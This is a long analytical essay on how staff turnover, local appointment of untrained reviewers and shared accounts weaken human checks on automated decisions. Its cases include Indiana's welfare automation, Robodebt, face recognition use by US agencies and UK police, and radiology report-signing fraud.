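Most research on turnover and quality concerns people who do the work themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about people who check a machine. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, used 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The damage was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the company's standard procedures. Higher turnover did not reduce performance in stores whose managers enforced the procedures.

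This is good news for an organisation that can turn its reviewers' work into a routine. But Ton and Huckman limit the conclusion to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks, which describes only part of oversight. Checking that a file contains two payslips is a known task, but reviewers also have to notice when the software starts making a new kind of mistake, and a procedure written before the mistake appeared may not help them.

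Turnover can cause faults that routine checks don't catch. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020) traced nearly 50 million devices from a Chinese contract electronics manufacturer back to the assembly line and week in which they were made. On average, 5.1 percent of a line's workers quit each week, with the most quitting just after the monthly payday and the fewest just before it. Devices made in the weeks just after payday later failed 10.2 percent more often than those made in the weeks just before.

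All of these devices had passed strict quality tests, which the assembly workers ran themselves on standard equipment. Moon and colleagues think less experienced workers left tiny flaws, such as slightly weak soldering, that the tests could not detect and that appeared only after months or years of use. After adjusting for workload, component quality and the manufacturer's growing experience with the product, they attributed a 7.1 to 7.6 percent increase in failures to the post-payday peak in turnover.

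A badly run assembly line could both drive workers away and make bad devices. Payday helps to separate the effect of turnover from that of bad management, because management would not get worse every month at payday. The estimate still assumes that payday affects quality only through people quitting. If the workers who stay are also more careless after payday, the true effect of turnover is smaller than estimated.

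Cause and effect are even harder to separate in research on nursing homes. Gandhi, Yu and Grabowski (2021), in *High Nursing Staff Turnover in Nursing Homes Offers Important Quality Information*, calculated an average yearly turnover of about 128 percent among nursing staff in the United States, and found that homes with better official ratings tended to have lower turnover. Poor management could explain both the bad ratings and the departures. The simple formula, qT, can also fail when turnover is this high. If a nurse needed a year to become competent, it would put 128 percent of the staff in training, while the exponential formula gives 72 percent.

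Teaching hospitals offer a cleaner comparison because new doctors arrive on a fixed date. In England, newly qualified doctors traditionally started on the first Wednesday in August. *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work* (Jen, Bottle and colleagues, 2009) compared emergency patients admitted on that day with those admitted on the last Wednesday in July. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the August group had about 6 percent higher odds of dying within the week, a result at the edge of statistical significance. *"July Effect"* (Young, Ranji and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 39 studies of such changeovers and found that the larger and better-designed ones more often reported higher mortality. The effect is small for such a large change of staff, perhaps because the senior doctors and nurses stay.

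### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with an IBM-led group of companies to modernise how the state decided who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance) and cash benefits. People would apply online or through call centres without having to meet a caseworker. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the existing system wasteful and fraudulent. According to *Caseworkers vs Computers* (Eubanks, 2013), accusations that caseworkers were inefficient, committed fraud and colluded with clients were central to Daniels's argument for the change.

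Many of the new staff were former state workers. In March 2007, more than 1,500 of them moved to Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), one of IBM's partners. They were about two-thirds of the roughly 2,200 employees who had handled food stamps, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers' switch* (2007). Federal law allowed only state civil servants to authorise food stamps, so ACS collected documents and recommended what a client should receive. The remaining state workers made the decision, which nominally kept a qualified human reviewer at the end of the process.

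Indiana had offered everyone a job because Texas had not done so in a similar project, where the loss of caseworkers became a serious problem. But many of Indiana's experienced staff may have left anyway. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that some caseworkers had started leaving in 2005 because they expected the outsourcing. A union official predicted high turnover among those who moved to ACS, and the state later included high staff turnover among dozens of complaints about the contractors. Even before the outsourcing, turnover among caseworkers had at times reached 35 percent a year.

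The new process started in October 2007 and eventually covered 59 of the state's 92 counties. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2007* (2009) describes how officials review a sample of households that a state has refused or cut off. The table uses the agency's figures for fiscal year 2007 and the following years to show the share of these refusals and cutoffs that were wrong.

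| Fiscal year (October to September) | Indiana | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4.30% | 6.91% |
| 2006 | 6.37% | 8.02% |
| 2007 | 5.90% | 10.94% |
| 2008 | 13.62% | 10.96% |
| 2009 | 13.69% | 9.41% |

Indiana's error rate more than doubled in the first year of the new process. The federal agency had tightened its reviews in 2007, a year before the increase, so a change in how officials counted errors doesn't explain it. The figures cover the whole state, including counties that still used the old process, so the rate in counties using the new process may have been higher.

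Indiana was wrongly refusing more people, but the share of food stamp cases in which it paid too much barely changed, from 10.29 percent in 2007 to 10.20 percent in 2009. The national average fell from 7.40 to 5.80 percent over the same period. If reviewers had only become more suspicious, overpayments would probably have fallen too, so it looks more like the process rejected people for reasons unrelated to whether they qualified.

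The available accounts fit that explanation. An 80-year-old woman lost her $97 monthly Medicaid payment because she didn't phone a hotline on a day she was in hospital with heart failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011). The state alleged in its lawsuit against IBM that workers routinely denied applications just to reduce the backlog. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists a zero-tolerance policy for errors, a demand that clients resubmit all their documents, and long waits at the call centres. A highly experienced reviewer following those rules would also have cut off many eligible people.

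Indiana also removed a form of review when it stopped giving clients their own caseworkers. Under the new process, anyone who answered the phone could handle any case, Government Technology reported. A caseworker who knew the client's circumstances might have asked why an elderly woman had missed a call. The head of the state agency later blamed many of the errors on too little face-to-face contact, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Official admits welfare privatization lacks personal touch*.

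The best study of the consequences, Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), compares counties that automated with counties that did not, using linked records on nearly 3 million recipients. It found that a year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15 percent for food stamps, 24 percent for cash benefits and 4 percent for Medicaid. Wu and Meyer attribute the differences between programmes largely to how hard it was for recipients to prove again that they still qualified. Among existing recipients, the needier ones were more likely to drop out. The decline in Medicaid enrolment largely persisted after the state dismantled the system. The study measures the combined effect of the changes, so it cannot separate the effect of losing staff from the effects of new rules and call centres.

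Later events suggest that the staff's qualifications weren't the main problem. Daniels cancelled IBM's contract in October 2009 but kept ACS, the contractor that screened the applications, and the state sent caseworkers back into the field. In fiscal year 2010, the rate of wrongful refusals fell to 4 percent, less than half the national average. Welfare advocates credited the return of caseworkers, while the state's lawyer credited direct management of ACS.

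IBM blamed an unexpected surge in applications and said there had never been enough caseworkers. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), the state's highest court ruled in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract. It also ruled that the trial court should not have excused IBM's performance on the grounds of the economic downturn, natural disasters or the surge. The court was interpreting a contract that gave IBM ways to deal with such events. Its ruling settled who was liable, but a shortage of reviewers could still have caused some of the errors.

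### Robodebt and the loss of manual checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer case of human review being removed. Before it started in 2015, compliance officers looked into mismatches between the income welfare recipients reported and the income in tax records, and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department often divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings while on benefits.

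Suppose someone had no income and claimed benefits from July to December, then found a job and earned 26,000 dollars between January and June. Both periods fall in the same Australian tax year, which starts in July. Averaging the income over that year gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, even for the months when the person earned nothing, and creates a debt that the person does not owe. Anyone who looked at the payslips would see the mistake. The scheme instead required recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with records several years old.

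The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal and that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. Better-trained reviewers could not have fixed the process, because many cases never reached a reviewer. Experience was also not enough for the staff who remained. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had the knowledge to oversee the system but no power to stop it, told the Commission that she had warned the department's leadership in 2017 about debts that staff had not properly checked. The scheme continued for more than two years after her warning.

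### TikTok's moderators

In 2025, TikTok planned to shift moderation work both to other workers and to AI. It planned to close a team of about 150 moderators in Berlin, and the trade union ver.di said that AI and outside contractors would take over their work. Staff went on strike over the plan in July. In August, TikTok put several hundred jobs at risk in Britain, where it planned to move work to other European offices and outside companies while relying more on AI.

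TikTok replaces a reviewer when a contractor in another country reviews a video that a Berlin employee would have reviewed. The contractor may be just as good, or may miss a German slur or a reference to local politics. When software decides alone, no reviewer is there to catch its mistakes. We can't tell from the number of jobs lost how many videos go to contractors and how many the software decides alone.

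TikTok defended its approach by saying that automated systems took down more than 85 percent of the content it removed for breaking its rules. That figure does not measure how many harmful videos stayed up or how many removals were mistakes. To find out whether the new arrangement is worse, someone would have to give the old and new moderators the same sample of videos, including some that the software had judged wrongly.

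### Experts who burn out

Experienced reviewers may also leave because overseeing AI has made their jobs worse. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes what practitioners told an industry panel for business students in New Zealand. They said that someone with little knowledge of a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Drafting used to take about 80 percent of the total effort and reviewing 20 percent, but now the reviewer does more than 80 percent. Reviewers sometimes let things through because they can't keep up.

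Tate and Yang report burnout and high turnover among experts in the organisations they spoke with. They say that if these experts resign, their replacements may be junior colleagues who are more willing to trust AI output and approve it quickly. Companies are also cutting junior jobs or not filling them, which makes it unclear where the next generation of experts will come from.

This is testimony from people in the industry, and the article doesn't report how many experts left, who replaced them or how many errors the replacements missed. The percentages are rough estimates of effort. Their account is plausible, though, because the least experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were much more likely to go along with a mistaken AI.

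If the account is right, the model of turnover at the start of this section is too optimistic. It treats q and T as independent, but each expert who resigns leaves fewer people to train newcomers and more work for the remaining experts, who may then resign too. Hiring replacements would then do little good unless the organisation also gave each reviewer less to check.

### The case for new reviewers

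Some turnover may improve oversight. A reviewer who has worked with the same system for years may have stopped looking closely, or may have become too friendly with the people whose work the system affects, which economists call capture. A newcomer has no old decisions to defend and may ask why everyone ignores a certain warning.

Daniels' accusation of collusion in Indiana was an argument of this kind. Figures from before the change give it some support. In 2007 the state overpaid 5.52 percent of its food stamp money, compared with 4.58 percent nationally, and wrongly refused fewer people than average. Lenient caseworkers would produce that pattern, but so would honest mistakes about clients' incomes. Overpayments remained just as common after the change, so if collusion was the cause, the new arrangement did not stop it.

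Financial auditing has more systematic evidence because some regulators require turnover, to keep auditors from becoming too close to the companies they check. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must hand over to someone else after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied a similar rule in China and found that auditors required more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first year.

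The improvement in the departing partner's last year can't be due to the new partner, who had not yet arrived. A likely explanation is that the departing partner knew a successor would soon read the file. Planned rotation can create that incentive, unlike a sudden resignation. The new partner is also a qualified auditor who takes over the firm's records and often much of its team, so the evidence does not support replacing experienced reviewers with untrained ones.

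Changing the whole audit firm seems riskier. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality accounts when the firm had served a client for only two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. It found no decline after nine years or more, which counts against the idea that long service makes auditors careless. However, most of these companies had chosen to change auditors, and companies with financial problems may do so more often.

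*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), which followed 30 divisions of one public agency, also suggests that moderate turnover can help. For tasks with detailed rules, performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. This partly agrees with Ton and Huckman's finding that turnover did no harm in stores with strict procedures. Neither study measured how well people caught a machine's errors.

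An organisation can estimate how many extra errors rotation must catch to be worthwhile. Suppose the invented team from the start of this section has no other turnover and moves each reviewer to a different job after five years. Yearly turnover is then 20 percent, and with six months of learning, 10 percent of the team is inexperienced at any time. The team misses 160 wrong outputs a year instead of 150, so rotation is worthwhile only if fresh attention catches more than ten errors a year that a settled team would have missed. That threshold would fall if a good handover shortened the learning period, and would rise to 40 if newcomers needed two years to learn.

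## Reviewers chosen by local offices

Head office can usually see from its personnel records when someone has replaced a reviewer who resigned, but it may never learn who the reviewers are if a branch chooses its own. National systems often leave this choice to branches because the people who write the rules seldom have to find staff for night and weekend shifts.

### Two lists that nobody compares

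An ordinary vacancy can lead a local office to appoint an untrained reviewer. A central body, such as a ministry or an agency's headquarters, decides that only people who have completed certain training may check a system's outputs. It gives each local office a number of user accounts, and a manager there assigns them to whoever is available, including people who have not taken the course. Waiting until they have would create a backlog that the manager must explain within days, while a mistake missed by an unprepared reviewer may come to light months later in another office, or never.

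The organisation usually has the information it needs to notice this, but in two places. The software supplier or the IT department has a list of people with accounts, and the training department has a list of people who completed the course. If U is the set of people with accounts and T is the set of people with the training, the share of reviewers who meet the requirement is

coverage = |U ∩ T| / |U|

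An agency needs both its list of account holders and its list of course certificates to work out what share of account holders have taken the course. With 200 accounts and 200 certificates, that share is zero if managers sent one group of people on the course and gave the accounts to another. Comparing the lists might take an afternoon, but the agency has to keep both and assign someone to compare them. The comparison also goes out of date as staff move between jobs.

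### Federal agencies in the United States

In *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found several versions of this gap among seven law enforcement agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. Between October 2019 and March 2022, the agencies used four outside services, some with billions of photographs, to search for suspects' faces. All seven began using the services without requiring any training in face recognition. The six agencies with usable data ran about 60,000 searches in total before they required training.

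Some of the staff who ran those 60,000 searches may have taken a course voluntarily, so untrained people may not have run all of them. The FBI's figures are more direct. Of the 196 staff who had accessed one service, Clearview AI, only 10 (about 5 percent) had completed face recognition training. FBI officials had told the bureau's AI Ethics Council and its Privacy and Civil Liberties Unit that certain staff had to take the training, but the FBI only recommended it. Anyone in those two bodies who assessed the FBI's use of Clearview would have counted on a requirement that didn't exist.

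Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of the immigration agency ICE, required training for Clearview, and many of its staff had taken it. But HSI had no process for checking that everyone with access had done so. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) did not even know how many of its staff used face recognition services or how often, so it had no list of users to compare with a list of trained people.

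By April 2023, two of the seven agencies required training. Of the other five, two were still using the services and three had stopped, according to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights. GAO does not say who gave users access, so it is unclear how many were chosen by local offices. Still, the FBI and CBP cases show that a headquarters can know very little about the people who do its reviewing.

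GAO made ten recommendations, and the agencies accepted all of them. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023, and the training must follow guidance from a scientific working group on facial identification. CBP let its two services expire, told staff to stop using such services, and created an online course for anyone who plans to use face recognition. In June 2024, HSI began checking that people have completed the training before they get a Clearview account. GAO has closed seven of the recommendations, including all five on training and the monitoring of users. The three still open concern privacy requirements, and two of them are for the Justice Department, which had given no date for completing them as of January 2026.

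GAO closed its recommendation to the FBI because the FBI now has a written requirement. That is progress, but a written rule is weak evidence of what users do, since FBI officials had once described a requirement that staff were not following. A new count to compare with the earlier 10 out of 196 would be more convincing.

It is also uncertain how much the training helps. According to GAO, the missing training covers how the technology works, which photographs are suitable and how to interpret the results. Someone could plausibly learn those things in an hour. CBP's online course also covers techniques for examining and comparing facial features, but the one-hour online courses that Towler and colleagues tested had no measurable effect on people's ability to compare faces. An agency could therefore train every reviewer without making them any better at comparing faces.

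### British police forces

In Britain, two people usually share the human check on police face searches. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* explains that the Police National Database combines data from all 43 police forces in England and Wales, among others, and that the Home Office procured the algorithm that searches it for faces. Trained and licensed officers run the searches. The investigator who requested the search must then look for other evidence before acting on a possible match.

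The central requirements mostly concern the officer who runs the search, but the investigator decides whether to knock on someone's door. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reported in November 2026 that investigators did not always receive the training and support they needed to understand what the technology can and cannot do. Biometric Update reports that existing guidance and training are mainly for database operators, and that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches. The people who rely on the software most may therefore know the least about its mistakes.

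A face recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update also reports that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. An operator who gets this wrong may pass the misunderstanding on to an investigator along with the match.

Nearly two-thirds of respondents to the Home Office survey of database users could not recall recent training, but so few eligible users responded that this figure is a rough guide at best. If everyone who did not respond remembered recent training, the share of all eligible users who could not recall any would be about 8 percent. If none of them did, it would be about 95 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey answers alone cannot narrow the range. People also forget courses they have taken, so attendance records would be better evidence than a survey.

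Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. According to LBC, they found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on face recognition and took inappropriate action as a result. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that wants much tighter limits on police use of the technology, says the inspection found that some officers treated the software's probability scores as entirely accurate. It also warns that forces' poor records could leave someone a suspect with no documented reason.

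Some forces have their own policies and safeguards, while others rely on what HMICFRS calls limited national guidance, so an investigator's preparation can depend on which force hired them. The forces' self-audits were meant to reveal such differences, but 31 forces had the missing auditors or incomplete returns already described. LBC reports that two of the rest audited the correct number of records and ten audited more than required. Only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales, or 28 percent, could therefore show that they had met the minimum.

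Even a complete set of audits would show little about the smaller forces. Two forces requested more than 25,000 searches each in the year to March 2026, while several requested fewer than 1,000. If there are about as many records as requests, the 1 percent rule requires a large force to check at least 250 records and a small one to check fewer than ten, so a small force could easily pass even if its reviewers often make mistakes.

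The central bodies also decide how many false matches reach these reviewers. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. Raising the threshold reduced both false and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month after feedback from forces, Biometric Update reports. A lower threshold is easier to defend if reviewers reliably discard the extra false matches, but nobody has shown that they do. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

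The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, found similar differences between forces. Its *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, summarizes five audits covering six forces, as the ICO audited South Wales and Gwent together. The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The matters it considered urgent included clear senior oversight, training for staff who use face recognition, and making sure those staff understand their roles.

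According to a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*, South Wales and Gwent police had trained staff overseeing facial recognition. Greater Manchester, by contrast, had not defined who was responsible for what. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), reporting on its work in March 2026, also mentions opportunities to strengthen staff training and keep policies up to date.

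These six forces may not be typical, because ICO (2025) describes the series as covering early adopters and the forces agreed to the audits. Forces that adopted the technology later, or are reluctant to be audited, could well be worse prepared.

Compliance was generally better for live face recognition, which scans passers-by, than for retrospective searches. That may be because a live deployment involves a specific team on a specific day, and in South Wales and Gwent it required a formal application beforehand. Retrospective searches happen at many desks throughout the year, so it is harder to know who is doing them. The later audit of London's Metropolitan Police fits this pattern. Biometric Update reported that 11 of its 29 recommendations concerned live use and 18 concerned retrospective use, including all three that the regulator marked urgent. The force still received an overall rating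 of "reasonable" for both. Because this rating covers many aspects of data protection, a force can receive it even if some of its reviewers have never had suitable training.

### An arrest in Reno

A local office's custom can also replace a check. In September 2023, a face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged a customer, Jason Killinger, as a possible match for a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Security guards stopped him and called the police. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. A newly qualified officer still arrested him for trespassing.

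The officer noticed the conflict between the licence and the match and phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle who the man was. The officer replied that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. This theory let him keep trusting the software despite good evidence that it was wrong. He had consulted a supervisor, but the sergeant's advice left the fingerprint check until after Killinger had lost his freedom.

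Killinger sued, and the main claims in the case have different standing.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Reno officers made thousands of unlawful arrests from face recognition matches because the city had not trained them properly | Killinger's lawsuit alleges this |
| The department's custom and policy was to accept matches from reputable businesses as a means of identification | The officer said so in a deposition, which is testimony under oath |
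| The arrest needed corroboration, had none and should never have happened | The officer testified to this in January 2026, according to Killinger's amended complaint |
| Officers thought the casino's software so reliable that they asked the casino to help identify suspects | Filings by the city's lawyers suggest this |

The officer also said he had made such arrests before, possibly hundreds of times. The casino's matches may usually have been correct, so this does not mean that hundreds of people were innocent. But a long run of apparently correct matches could easily have strengthened the custom.

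Reno had no policy on face recognition, so the officer did not violate a local training rule. But the US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, and the department's custom let officers rely on a casino's match instead of judging probable cause themselves. The officer has since attended a training session and said he would decide differently now. Earlier training might have prevented the arrest, but he might have followed his sergeant's instruction anyway.

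The casino settled with Killinger. In late March 2026, a federal judge allowed him to add the city as a defendant over its allegedly poor training. The ruling does not establish that the city is liable.

### One weak office among forty

GAO, the police inspectorate and the data protection regulator found that training, policies and records were missing, but they did not measure how many false matches each reviewer caught. A hypothetical example can show the effect of a difference in detection rates, and why a national figure would hide it.

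Suppose 40 offices each receive 100 wrong outputs a year. In 39 of them, reviewers catch 70 percent. In the last, where the manager gave the work to whoever was free, they catch 50 percent. The national detection rate is

(39 × 70% + 1 × 50%) / 40 = 69.5%

An official who expected 70 percent would be unlikely to investigate a shortfall of half a point, because with 4,000 wrong outputs in total, chance alone typically moves the national figure by about 0.7 points. But the weak office misses 50 wrong outputs a year, while each of the others misses 30. Someone the system wrongly flags in that office's area is therefore two-thirds more likely to suffer the consequences than someone wrongly flagged elsewhere, and probably cannot choose a different office.

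The size of the office also matters. The next table shows the results when the weak office handles a different share of the work and the detection rates stay the same.

| Wrong outputs in the weak office | Wrong outputs in each of the other 39 | National detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 69.98% |
| 100 | 100 | 69.5% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 62.2% |

A weak office noticeably changes a national average only if it handles a large share of the work. Some British police forces run more than 25 times as many searches as others, so an average across all forces would reveal almost nothing about the smallest ones.

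Publishing a separate rate for each office would help, but small samples can mislead. If the central body tested every office with ten seeded errors and investigated any that caught five or fewer, it would identify the weak office 62 percent of the time. It would also investigate about six of the 39 good offices because of bad luck. With 100 seeded errors per office and a cutoff of 60, the test would identify the weak office 98 percent of the time and wrongly flag, on average, fewer than one good office. But 100 extra searches is a noticeable amount of work for a police force that runs fewer than 1,000 a year. Spreading them over several years might be easier, but the office's reviewers may change in that time.

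### Reasons to let local offices choose

Local managers know things about their staff that a central office does not. A manager may have seen that one officer always asks for a second source and that another signs whatever arrives. Certificates and length of service are poor predictors of accuracy in comparing faces, so a manager's impression could be a better guide than a central list of course graduates. A serious weakness of these impressions is that managers rarely find out about the errors their staff missed.

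Reviewers who know the area can also catch mistakes that comparing faces would not reveal. A local investigator may know that the man in the custody photograph moved away years ago or has a brother who looks like him. Big Brother Watch is concerned about arrests for crimes in towns that the suspect has never visited, and a few local enquiries might prevent some of these. But a local reviewer may also have a grudge against a familiar suspect that a reviewer in another city would not have.

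HMICFRS notes that police use retrospective face recognition to identify missing and dead people as well as suspects. Speed matters more in some of these cases than in others. If a confused elderly man cannot give his name at two in the morning, it would be hard to justify waiting until the only trained reviewer returns from holiday. Misidentifying him is also easier to correct than a wrongful arrest. A force could reasonably let a less prepared substitute help identify a missing person and still require a qualified reviewer before anyone arrests a suspect.

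Central bodies do not always do this better than local offices. The Justice Department was late in issuing its face recognition policy, and British national bodies have given forces little guidance. Some forces did well anyway. West Yorkshire Police did not wait for a national product, and the inspectorate singled out its FaceReveal software, which is used to manage and analyse face recognition searches, as effective.

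Local offices can keep the choice of reviewers if a central body sets the standard and checks the results. The inspectorate's recommendations roughly follow this approach. According to Biometric Update, they call for every force to adopt a policy by mid-2027 and for the College of Policing, which sets standards for police training, to review what database users learn. By the end of 2027, the National Police Chiefs' Council would specify what information forces must collect, and a new national face recognition system would come with mandatory training. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also announces plans for an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

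Mandatory training would make it easier to find reviewers who have not taken the course, but it would not show whether a force's reviewers catch false matches. For that, the force would need to record who reviewed each match, what the reviewer concluded and whether later evidence confirmed it. Even then, it would learn little about true matches that reviewers rejected, because investigators seldom look again at someone they have ruled out.

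## When the person on record is not the person who reviewed

Recording who reviewed each match helps only if the record is accurate. Software usually records which account someone used, and a form records a signature, but neither proves who looked at the output. When someone informally stands in for the designated reviewer, the record can therefore look complete but name the wrong person.

### Covered shifts and shared accounts

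Suppose the only approved reviewer in an office is ill and a colleague works through the queue. If the colleague uses their own account, the log shows their name, and anyone who compares it with the list of approved reviewers will notice the substitution. But the colleague's account may lack permission to approve outputs, in which case the easiest solution is to borrow the absent reviewer's password. The log then records the colleague's work under the absent reviewer's name. Sick-leave, rota or door-pass records would reveal this, but only if somebody compares them with the log. Strict permissions can therefore make a log less accurate in an office with no approved deputy.

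When several people share one account all year, attendance records are less useful, because the account's owner may well have been at work that day. An auditor could look for sessions open on two computers at once, or for more hours than one person could work, but neither check would catch two people who take turns at the same desk. The same problem arises when people rent their accounts to strangers, as some raters of AI outputs do.

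Sharing also spoils the tests that are meant to find weak reviewers. Suppose the account's owner handles 80 percent of the cases and catches 70 percent of the wrong outputs, while a stand-in handles the rest and catches 30 percent. Seeded errors would give the account a detection rate of

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

A manager would probably conclude that the owner had become a little careless and send the owner on a refresher course, while the stand-in would go on missing 70 percent of the errors. If the two worked different shifts, breaking the results down by shift would reveal the difference.

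### An assistant reads and a doctor signs

A qualified person can also sign for work that someone else did. Several American prosecutions and lawsuits concern this practice in radiology. People wrote the draft reports in these cases, but the arrangement resembles AI oversight because a qualified doctor was supposed to check each draft before a hospital relied on it.

Using an assistant can be proper. Ridley explains in *Teleradiology firm RSI hit with ghosting-related charges* that the standard of care in 2009 let radiology practice assistants, who are not physicians, do a preliminary review of the images. The radiologist then had to examine the images independently, correct the draft and submit the final report under their own signature. Radiologists call it "ghosting" when a doctor signs a report without examining the images.

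Lawful delegation becomes concealed substitution when someone signs for a check they did not make. This is true even if the assistant is skilled, because the hospital paid for a doctor's opinion and believes it has one. Oversight can still be poor when nothing is concealed. For example, a radiologist who glances at each image for two seconds may miss most of the assistant's mistakes.

### The prosecution of Rajashakher Reddy

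Rajashakher Reddy was a radiologist who owned Reddy Solutions, an Atlanta company that read scans remotely for hospitals, many of which had no full-time radiologist. The company issued up to 2,000 reports a day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011), thousands of reports between May 2007 and January 2008 carried Reddy's signature even though he had not looked at the images. Assistants had reviewed the images and written the reports. Sometimes Reddy only logged in to sign, and sometimes employees signed for him with his electronic password. Dozens of reports were signed while he was on a plane without internet access.

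Federal investigators subpoenaed RSI in January 2008 and compared the reports in Reddy's name with a log of who had opened which images. Prosecutors said Reddy responded by having employees destroy access records and invent new ones. In July 2011 a jury convicted him on 32 of 37 counts, including fraud and obstruction of the investigation. The judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison and ordered him to repay $919,000, according to the Justice Department's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011).

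In *United States v. Reddy* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals vacated all the convictions and ordered a retrial because the trial judge had wrongly excluded a defence expert. The prosecution's claims are therefore still allegations, though considerable evidence supports them. The Georgia Composite Medical Board's *November 2014 Public Board Actions List* (2014) includes a reinstatement order for Reddy but gives no reasons for it.

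The appeals ruling also describes a long argument about the log, which had seemed to show who did the work.

| Radiologist and period | Reports issued | Images viewed, according to the log | Views as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy, whole period | 71,512 | 5,840 | 8.2% |
| Reddy, July 4, 2007 | 253 | 26 | 10.3% |
| Another RSI radiologist, who had worked at Upson hospital | about 7,077 | 64 | 0.9% |

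On these figures the other radiologist looks about nine times worse than Reddy, yet the indictment alleged no fraud in any other RSI doctor's reports. The defence said the log recorded only images opened through RSI's main server in Atlanta, so the work of a doctor who used a server at a client's hospital would not appear in it. Reddy said he had often worked at Upson. RSI's head of IT, a prosecution witness, called the logs "junk". An assistant testified that the figure for July 4 was "ridiculous", because Reddy had been giving him feedback on hundreds of reports all day.

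Prosecutors had other evidence. If Reddy reviewed all 71,512 reports himself in about eight months, he averaged nearly 300 a day with no days off, or one every two and a half minutes over a twelve-hour day. The government's radiology expert thought this physically impossible, while defence witnesses said he worked extraordinarily long hours. The reports signed during flights are harder to explain by a gap in the log. Still, if Reddy dictated a report before take-off and an employee released it later, it would look much the same as one he had never seen.

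The excluded expert, a radiologist named Benjamin Sacks, had compared 1,060 images with the reports in Reddy's name and agreed with 1,053 of them. The appeals court thought this could help a jury decide whether a radiologist had done the work, since assistants would presumably have made more mistakes. How much it helps depends on the assistants' accuracy. If they were right 95 percent of the time when working alone, Sacks should have disagreed with about 53 of their reports, and his seven disagreements would strongly favour Reddy. At 99 percent, he should have disagreed with about 11, which is too close to seven to show who did the work. The higher figure is conceivable because most of the images were plain X-rays, which RSI's other radiologists tended to leave in favour of better-paid complex work. Giving the assistants the same images without a doctor's help would have been a more direct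 test.

Sacks's sample also had flaws. He chose which images to review from random batches of 50, and only 336 of the 1,060 came from the relevant part of the period in the indictment. The court held that the jury could have weighed such flaws for itself. It also noted that the government had no evidence that misread images had harmed any patient.

### Cases that employees reported

Justia's *United States v. Chikvashvili* (2017) describes a similar case in Maryland, in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Rafael Chikvashvili, the former head of the imaging company Alpha Diagnostics, on two counts of health care fraud resulting in death. The company had billed technicians' X-ray readings as physicians' work. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that Chikvashvili had a copy of a real doctor's signature put on the reports or forged it himself. Employees without medical degrees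 missed congestive heart failure in two patients, who both died. According to the trial evidence, one of them would have gone to an acute care hospital if the condition had been detected.

The named doctors' signatures would have reassured anyone who looked only at the finished reports. Asking the doctors whether they had written the reports would have exposed the fraud quickly. In fact, two employees contacted the authorities in 2013, according to I Advance Senior Care's *Md. healthcare provider sentenced for fraud, patient death*.

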